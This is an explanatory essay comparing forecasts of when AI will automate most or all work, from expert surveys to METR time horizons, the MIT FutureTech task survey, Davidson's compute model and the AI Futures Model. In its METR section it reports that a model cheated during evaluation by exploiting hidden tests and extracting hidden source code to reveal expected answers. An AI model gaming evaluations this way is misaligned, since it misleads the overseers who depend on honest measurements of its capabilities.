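The estimate for 2023 was probably too high, though it is hard to check because nobody measured the share of paid tasks that AI could do that year. In 2025, in the first round of GDPval, the best model matched or beat professionals in 47.6 percent of comparisons, on digital tasks that came with all the necessary files. The 2018 survey covers all paid work, including cleaning, building and nursing. However, GDPval compares models with experienced professionals, while the survey asked only about the level of a typical human. The estimate of 60 percent by 2028 could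 be closer, because GDPval scores had risen to 74 percent by February 2026. But AI can't reach 60 percent of all paid tasks through office work alone unless office work makes up at least 60 percent of those tasks.

### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI. The panel's definition of AGI does not require AI to do any physical work, or more than 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in each occupation.

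The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which overstates it. The year 2050 is the midpoint only of the futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 percent some time in the later 2050s. (Combining medians from separate questions in this way is only approximate.)

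The panellists were also predicting when a majority of their own panel would agree that AGI exists. A vote gives the institute a way to settle whether a system meets the definition. But the vote could come years late if panellists are slow to accept that a system qualifies, or too early if an impressive product persuades them before anyone has tested it in every occupation. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045.

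Questions of this type are also easy to misreport. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that presented the panel, objected to how the institute had reported an earlier question about scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say that a "rapid" scenario fitted best. The average expert's answer was 23 percent, which the institute presented as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly, because someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario may think it has almost no chance of coming true. The institute corrected the report. Its AGI question does ask for a probability, so this mistake doesn't affect the 80 percent, though that figure is still the probability of a particular vote result.

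### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic has published a much earlier date, telling the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025 that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The phrase "powerful AI" comes from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who uses it to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

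In late 2025, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned Anthropic's prediction into three checkable conditions in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* AI systems would be able to automate AI research and development almost completely, do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as false if AI systems are obviously incapable of any of these at the start of July 2027. He gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

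Greenblatt gave Anthropic's date a 6 percent chance, but he thought systems at least this capable were more likely than not within ten years, well ahead of LEAP's 2050. His main objection was that Anthropic's date required much faster progress than the measured trends. Anthropic's own confidence is unclear, since some of its statements seem to imply a probability above 50 percent and others only "a substantial chance". Greenblatt assumed about 50 percent, and pointed out that a single miss would be weak evidence against a forecaster who had given even odds.

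Anthropic had not published intermediate predictions for 2026, so he wrote some on its behalf by working backwards from March 2027. These predictions describe what AI would do inside an AI company.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
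| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Full automation of research engineering | All or virtually all |

By autumn 2026, progress seems to have fallen behind this schedule. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a September working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy, reports that the best systems complete AI research and development tasks that take human experts hours to days. That would fit Greenblatt's entries for the spring better than his entry for September. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though they may need hours or days. The two AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues had the original authors grade also suggest a lag, since the agents managed the engineering but not the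 judgement about what to try next.

Progress has also been faster than the trend behind Greenblatt's 6 percent. He expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. He expected AI to succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a full working day by early 2027. If "hours to days" fairly describes ordinary work inside the companies, AI may already do so. So far, progress has fallen between his expectations and the schedule he drew up for Anthropic.

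The forecast is still unsettled, and some people who follow AI research closely have become more confident in early dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research rapidly produces better AI. But automating AI research would meet only one of Greenblatt's three conditions, and the working paper suggests that this field may well be automated first, because the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is what AI companies know best. A company could automate its own research in 2027 and still need more time to automate other remote work.

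Amodei's shorter-range forecasts about coding seem to have been right about the direction but too early. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by sometime between June and September of that year, and might write essentially all of it by about March 2026. Greenblatt judged that the 90 percent prediction had not come true, though he called the situation complicated. According to the working paper, some research staff at leading companies were delegating all their coding to AI by September 2026. Even a correct forecast about lines of code would have been weak evidence of what share of tasks AI could do, because Anthropic's employees estimated in 2025 that Claude sped them up by only 20 to 40 percent while it was already writing a large share of their code.

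### How good the forecasters have been

Sarma and colleagues point out that none of these groups has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. But we can check whether the groups keep moving their predicted dates later and how well they forecast nearer milestones.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. It shortened by 20 years in the last two and a half years alone. These results don't fit the common suspicion that experts always put AGI the same comfortable distance away. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of old predictions, based on limited data, that did find a tendency to place it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever the question came up. If the surveyed researchers were just repeating a fixed distance, their expected date would have moved later.

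Older surveys make the recent shift look less like steady learning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount a 1972 poll in which most people at a London lecture series thought, correctly, that something like human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012, the median date for HLMI was 2040, about the same as in December 2024. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 gave dates of 2061 and 2060. Experts' median dates therefore moved later and then earlier again, partly because the respondents differed, with over 40 percent of those in 2012 coming from groups devoted to AGI.

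Forecasts for specific tasks have also moved in both directions. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year, while the HLMI date moved by 13 years. One possible explanation is that researchers became more optimistic about harder work that the list of tasks leaves out. Another is that the launch of ChatGPT between the two surveys changed the general mood more than it changed estimates for particular tasks.

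Some milestones seem to have arrived early. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave each of two tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI by 2028: building a payment processing site from scratch, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Given how much coding AI companies now delegate to AI, both tasks very probably met that standard more than a year early. This alone doesn't show that the respondents were too cautious, because half of all milestones should arrive before their even-odds dates if the forecasts are well calibrated.

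LEAP's spring 2026 survey is a cleaner test. When it opened, METR's highest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Mythos result came 18 days later, at a little over three hours. It had already passed the public's forecast for the whole year and was within half an hour of the other two. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2028. One more doubling from the Mythos result would give a little over six hours, so these dates also look late unless progress slows down.

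People who underestimate next year's software benchmark results may be underestimating AI progress in general, in which case LEAP's forecast of 2050 is also too late. But a time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure ability at negotiation, plumbing or work whose results take months to judge. Someone who thinks the remaining tasks are much harder can be wrong about every benchmark and still be right about when models will be able to do everything a person can.

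The choice of experts affects the answers too. In 2018, attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know more, but they have also chosen to work on the technology and often have a financial interest in its success. A survey that finds participants through academic publications, as AI Impacts does, will tend to reflect the views of the more cautious group.

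That caution may be fading. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, reports that it has become very hard to find concrete tasks about which colleagues would say "Surely AI will not be able to do *that* anytime soon". When asked, some reply that AI will soon enough surpass people at every cognitive task. This is one person's impression from November 2026, almost two years after AI Impacts last collected answers.

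## Forecasts built from measured trends and models

Forecasters can measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend instead of relying on opinion. Four such forecasts explain their methods in enough detail to check. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that models can finish. MIT FutureTech, a research group, tracks how often experienced workers would accept a model's written work. Davidson's 2023 model starts from the computing power used for training, and the AI Futures Model now starts mainly from how much AI speeds up programmers. Nobody has measured an AI system doing the last of the tasks that people do, so each forecast depends on an assumption about how its trend will behave as AI approaches them.

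### METR's time horizons

METR runs each model on a suite of tasks, mostly in software or research engineering, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time people needed to complete it. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
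|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from the table METR published in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revised version of the suite. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 percent.

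From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months. The doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting year. In the January table, it is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

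A software task that takes a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours, is 125 times as long as one that takes 16 hours. The horizon therefore has to double about seven times from 16 hours before a model has an even chance of finishing the year-long task.

| Doubling time | Seven doublings take | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | 28 months | Mid-2028 |
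| 131 days | 30 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | 45 months | End of 2029 |

The dates differ by only two years because, with exponential growth, even a large change in the target changes the number of doublings needed by only a few. Requiring success four times in five would add two or three doublings. But all the dates depend on a trend measured on tasks of up to about 16 hours continuing to tasks more than a hundred times longer.

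The measurements have also become less trustworthy as the horizon has grown. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model's intermediate submissions in one task contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same agent software. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five difficult tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

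Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of software work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon is around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies. If METR's figure is 16 hours, the horizon is about 320 hours for the first kind and five to eight for the second. That is a 40- to 60-fold difference, which would take nearly two years to cross at one doubling every four months. A correct extrapolation from METR's suite could therefore give dates that are too late for some programming and too early for much of the rest.

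How much this matters depends on whether the gap is stable. Redwood Research does not see the gap on internal tasks growing rapidly, so a forecaster could allow for it by adding a fixed delay of about half a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that the gap is widening. He reports that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. That record covers only four months at one company, but it comes from real work. If the gap is widening, a fixed delay isn't enough, and dates forecast from the benchmark trend become less accurate the further ahead they are.

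Outside software, forecasters often have no trend to extend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest results. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, and the models did worse on those that needed judgement. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which works best when a computer can check the result at once, as it can by running a program's tests. Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take months.

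METR's trend can be used to estimate roughly when language models will be able to complete long, checkable software tasks. Estimating when they will be able to do everything people do would require a time horizon and a growth rate for every other kind of work, and a reason to think that tasks in those kinds of work are hard because they are long.

### MIT FutureTech's survey of written work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement outside software. The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out the 63 percent in which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 turned these tasks into short written examples that included all the necessary information. Five models from a pool of 41, dating from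 June 2023 to August 2025, then answered each example in at most 700 words.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without changes. The July 2026 version of the study includes 60,845 ratings covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Across all models, old and new, 60 percent of answers were good enough to use, 49.7 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. The best models reached 60 percent on tasks of about an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025.

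To describe how success depends on length and on time, Mertens and colleagues use a logistic equation:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α + β log₁₀(T) + δR

Here p is the chance that an answer is acceptable, z is the log-odds of success, T is the time a person would need, and R is the model's release date in years. The constant α sets the starting level, β is the change in log-odds when a task is ten times longer, and δ is the change in log-odds when a model is released one year later.

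The slope β is surprisingly flat, at −0.27 with all models pooled and no release-date term. Mertens and colleagues get −1.08 when they fit the same kind of curve to METR's earlier data. If models succeed 60 percent of the time on one task, a slope of −0.27 means they succeed 53 percent of the time on a task ten times as long and 47 percent on one a hundred times as long. With a slope of −1.08, those rates fall to 34 and 15 percent. The steeper slope means that progress on METR's tasks makes one band of task lengths after another feasible, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call "crashing waves". In their own survey, success rises on short and long tasks together, which they call a "rising tide".

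The researchers looked for flaws that might explain the difference. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data changed the slope only to −0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They favor the explanation that the work differs, since METR's tasks have more clearly right and wrong results. The format may contribute too. It is a little odd that 700 words can be an acceptable answer to a task that takes a person several days, and a rater may accept a sensible short answer to a long task, while a long program that doesn't run fails.

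For the best models, δ is 0.411, so the log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year. Going from a success rate of 70 percent (log-odds of 0.85) to 80 percent (log-odds of 1.39) requires a rise of 0.54, which takes 1.3 years. The table continues the calculation, starting from 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

| Rise in success rate | Rise in log-odds | Years needed | Reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
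| 70 to 80 percent | 0.54 | 1.3 | Late 2026 |
| 80 to 90 percent | 0.81 | 2.0 | Late 2028 |
| 90 to 99 percent | 2.40 | 5.8 | Autumn 2034 |

Going from 80 to 99 percent takes almost eight years, six times as long as going from 70 to 80, even though the underlying rate of progress is constant. The published projections are similar. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 on most of the tasks in their survey, depending on how long the task is. They expect near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker by about 2035. They regard these figures as upper bounds because growth in computing power and algorithmic progress may slow.

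The study also gives a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that models can do at a fixed success rate, which looks faster than METR's trend. The comparison is misleading. With a nearly flat curve, doubling the length of a task hardly lowers the chance of success, so a small improvement in the model is enough to make up for it. In log-odds the order is reversed. One doubling every four months along a slope of −1.08 raises the log-odds on a task of fixed length by nearly 1.0 a year, more than twice the 0.411 in the MIT survey. At that pace, going from 70 to 99 percent would take less than four years instead of nine. (This is only a rough comparison, since the slope comes from older data than the doubling time.)

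The forecast is least reliable at high success rates. For most tasks, the fitted success rates at the start of the period lay between 44 and 67 percent, and the trend covers only 15 months. All predictions above 90 percent come from the shape of the logistic curve. Mertens and colleagues tried one other curve and got similar results, but they warn that others could give materially different dates. The equation also assumes that tasks of the same length have the same chance of success. If one task in twenty needs something that language models can't do at all, the average will level off near 95 percent, and a curve fitted to data from around 60 percent would not show that limit.

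A 99 percent success rate in this survey would also not mean 99 percent task coverage, because the selection had already removed 37 percent of the tasks in the catalogue, including those that are mainly physical. Many of the remaining tasks are only partly done in writing. Among job families, installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate, at 69 percent, and legal work has the lowest, at 49.8 percent. A model can evidently write an acceptable answer about a repair, but somebody still has to carry out the repair. Because each example had to contain all the information needed, the survey also excludes opening files, using software and finding things out from other people over several conversations.

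### Davidson's compute model

Davidson published his model in June 2023 to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, measured by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. At the time, he thought AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive work. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still one of the few that directly address the time between partial and full automation.

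He measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new algorithms get the same result from half as many operations, the same hardware provides twice the effective compute. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks would take 10³² operations, and training it to do all of them would take 10³⁶. The second figure is 10,000 times the first, though he thought any multiple from ten to 100 million was plausible.

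The evidence for this factor is weak and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which suggests a factor of roughly 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people and chimpanzees suggest only about 100. The factor could be well over 100,000 if some tasks require training on problems that take months to play out. But it could be smaller if automating part of a job is so awkward that an AI able to do so usefully would already be close to doing the whole job.

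Davidson expected companies to gain one of the four factors of ten fairly quickly by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. The other three would come from better algorithms, better chips and more spending, at a combined rate of about 0.4 factors of ten a year, for a total of around eight years. A more detailed version of the calculation that assumed no help from AI gave 12 years.

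Including AI's help with research cut this to five. In the model, automating a share x of research tasks multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the tasks that are left. Output therefore at least doubles when half of the tasks are automated, and rises at least fivefold at 80 percent. It can rise further if many copies of the AI work on the automated tasks, but with Davidson's best guess the remaining human work limits the total gain to 1/(1 − x)³, or 125 times at 80 percent. Across 10,000 simulations he ran with different inputs, the median time from 20 to 100 percent was 2.9 years, and the median date for full automation of cognitive tasks was 2043.

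The published summary of Davidson's model gives the effective compute needed to automate 20 percent and 100 percent of cognitive tasks. If tasks were spread evenly between these points on a logarithmic scale, each further fifth of the tasks would need ten times as much effective compute as the one before. Moving from 80 to 100 percent would then take nine times as much additional compute as reaching 80 percent. It would take less than nine times as long, because compute in the model grows exponentially, and faster still once AI does most of the research. The step from 80 to 100 percent can even take less time than the step from 60 to 80 percent, despite needing a disproportionate amount of compute.

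That result depends on treating every missing ability as a shortage of effective compute. Davidson acknowledged that the model leaves out the data and training environments that AI might need for some tasks, as well as the delay between developing a system and deploying it. The model also assumes smooth progress. After allowing for such problems, he kept a median of three years but gave a 10 percent chance that the transition would take more than 20 years. The simulations had given a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 12.5 years.

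His date is even more sensitive to the assumptions. When he lowered the median requirement for full automation from about 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹, the median year moved from 2043 to 2034. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still use effective compute in their model, but they increasingly doubt that a single number for training compute can determine what a system can do.

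### The AI Futures Model

That model is the AI Futures Model, and its forecasts have moved a lot in a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, relied on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from new data, which led them to shorten the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also made a judgement that an automated coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of one year, rather than three, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that decision alone brings his date forward by about six months.

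By August, the group preferred a measure with a less arbitrary endpoint. Lifland and colleagues estimated how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies, and how fast this speed-up is growing. A speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling of the excess every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028.

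The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's own survey in April 2026 found an average speed-up of 4. Changing one input at a time shows roughly how much this uncertainty affects the forecast.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months | Automated coder |
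|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Speed-up of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |

Anthropic employees who had reported that AI sped up their work by a factor of 1.25 reported a factor of 4 seven months later. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is one doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after a correction for the unusually strong Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo estimates five months, because he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the excess is growing more slowly. The employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues accept this, but reply that a constant bias would leave the doubling time roughly the same. If growth stays exponential, even large errors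 move the forecast date by only about a year.

Like the MIT projection, the simple model can be read as assuming steady progress in the log-odds of AI's coverage. If AI does a share a of the programming instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the total speed-up is 1/(1 − a). A speed-up of 2 would then mean that AI does half of the work, and a speed-up of 20 that it does 95 percent. The excess over 1 is a/(1 − a), the ratio of automated to remaining work. If this ratio doubles at a steady pace, its logarithm, the log-odds of coverage, rises in a straight line. Doubling every five months adds 1.66 a year to the log-odds, four times the rate in the MIT survey. On this simplified reading, AI would go from covering half of programming to covering 80 percent in 10 months, 95 percent in 21 and 99 percent in 33.

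It would never reach 100 percent, because the log-odds of 100 percent are infinite. The full AI Futures Model avoids this problem by assumption. It uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate and sets the curve's ceiling above 100 percent, so the curve reaches 100 percent at a finite level of capability. The next table shows the effect with an invented ceiling of 105 percent. The numbers are steps along the curve's horizontal axis, measured from its midpoint.

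| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling of 100 percent | Ceiling of 105 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 | −0.1 |
| 80 percent | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90 percent | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 99 percent | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 percent | Never | 3.0 |

With the higher ceiling, the last fifth takes 1.8 steps, compared with 1.3 for the 30 percentage points before it. With a ceiling of 101 percent, the last fifth would take 3.3 steps. Lifland and colleagues set the ceiling above 100 percent because otherwise people would always remain better at some important coding tasks, which they think is unrealistic. That belief is reasonable for programming, but because the model assumes that AI will finish the last tasks, it can't be evidence that AI will do so. The model can only help estimate when, and that estimate depends on how far above 100 percent the ceiling is.

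The automated coder is only the first milestone. In the model, AI then speeds up the research that improves AI, leading to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's newest forecasts, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) put the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, depending on the forecaster. They also think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

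The main reason for the change was a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

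| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only the runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
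| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on the same recent acceleration, much of it at one company. If that acceleration is temporary or mismeasured, those forecasts will all be wrong. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed to predict the observation, using only the rare runs that matched it. The researchers looked into why it failed but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that their post may contain errors.

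Outsiders also can't fully check the evidence. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's conclusions convincing and the doubling of pace unsurprising, but notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report, which is probably the most important part for a forecast about the last tasks. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, yet in its own public tests that same month, models failed to design a single useful evaluation. Both findings can be true, because the companies have stronger models than the public ones METR tested, and because AI can greatly speed up research while people still make the important choices. By Davidson's formula, research at least doubles in speed when AI does half of the tasks.

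If the acceleration lasts, it will matter more for the last tasks than any detail of the curves. In the MIT projection, going from 80 to 99 percent takes almost eight years because the projection assumes the pace of 2024 and 2025 continues. Doubling that pace would cut the wait to about four years, and a pace that kept rising would cut it further. But a faster pace only helps with tasks that better AI research can solve. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI in November as able to automate all white-collar work, but their measurements cover only programming and AI research. They infer the rest because they expect that a superhuman researcher would soon find out how to build an AI that can do it.

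## The argument that the remaining tasks are harder

The popular claim about the last 20 percent implies a much slower finish than Lifland and colleagues expect. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Tasks differ in how difficult they are for machines.
2. AI systems learn to do the easier tasks first.
3. The remaining tasks are therefore harder, on average, than the ones AI systems can already do.
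4. As coverage nears 100 percent, the difficulty of the next tasks rises faster than the capability of AI systems.
5. The last fifth of the tasks therefore takes a disproportionate amount of time.

The claim that the remaining tasks are harder follows almost entirely from the order in which AI systems learn tasks. If they always learn the easiest remaining task next, every task they haven't learned is harder than every task they have. Similarly, if a jumper faces ten hurdles between 100 and 109 centimetres high and can clear only the lowest eight, the other two are higher, but only by a few centimetres. Predicting how much longer the jumper must train requires knowing how high those two hurdles are and how quickly the jumper is improving. Only the fourth step of the argument about AI addresses how hard the remaining tasks are relative to the pace of improvement, so the conclusion depends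 mostly on that step.

Tasks are also not automated strictly in order of difficulty. AI companies work on tasks that customers will pay for, that have plenty of data, and that a computer can grade. Some tasks may remain because nobody has seriously tried to automate them. The more of these there are, the less reason there is to expect the remaining tasks to be harder than those already automated.

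"Difficulty" here means the level of capability an AI system needs to do a task. Measuring this by the order in which AI learns tasks would be circular, so researchers need a measure that is available beforehand. Many use the time a person takes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) argues that human time mixes the demands of a task with differences in ability between people, and counts the steps in the task instead. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh prefer the amount of computation a machine needs. They point out that adding two numbers takes a basic computer one operation but probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation.

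### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that formal reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard, roughly the reverse of what people find. He suggested that this is because natural selection has had far longer to improve perception and movement than formal reasoning. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) develops this explanation into a theory of which tasks AI will learn first.

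Erdil argues that genes hold too little information for evolution to have written our skills directly into the brain. The human genome contains about 400 megabytes, while storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take something like 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution could therefore only improve the brain's general design and the way it learns. Erdil also estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single high-end AI chip, and that today's AI systems use more computation and far more data than a person does. If people are still better at something, the brain must have better algorithms for it.

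He expects those better algorithms for skills that are old and have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is too recent. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it, so it faced little selection pressure until human culture began to develop quickly.

This also explains why the pattern seems paradoxical. People judge a task to be hard if the best performers are much better than the average person. Walking across a cluttered room looks easier than mathematics because evolution has brought nearly everyone close to the same high standard of walking, while few people are good at mathematics. Erdil suggests using this as a forecasting rule. The bigger the gap between the best people and the median person after equal training, the earlier AI should learn the task, especially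 if there is more data about it than a person could take in over a lifetime.

He therefore expected early automation of software engineering, much of senior management, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and art that needs no physical skill. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. Working in person isn't enough to put a job in the later group, since teachers and pharmacists mostly don't need unusual dexterity.

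Software engineering has gone much as he predicted, though models could already write useful code when he made the prediction. He was less clearly right about digital art, since agents still fail about four fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which involve design, video or 3D modelling. One could reply that 3D modelling belongs with the hard tasks because it needs good visual perception, but the theory would then fit either result, which makes it hard to test.

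Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applied the idea to about 19,000 tasks in the O\*NET catalogue. Three AI models scored each task from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much human performance varies, how much data exists, how far the task depends on knowledge people can't put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, engineering and science scored as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest. This agrees with Erdil's list, which is expected because the index uses his criteria. However, the scores for unspoken knowledge tended to move in the opposite direction from the other three. A task can apparently be easy by one standard and hard by another, which makes it doubtful that tasks have a single order of difficulty.

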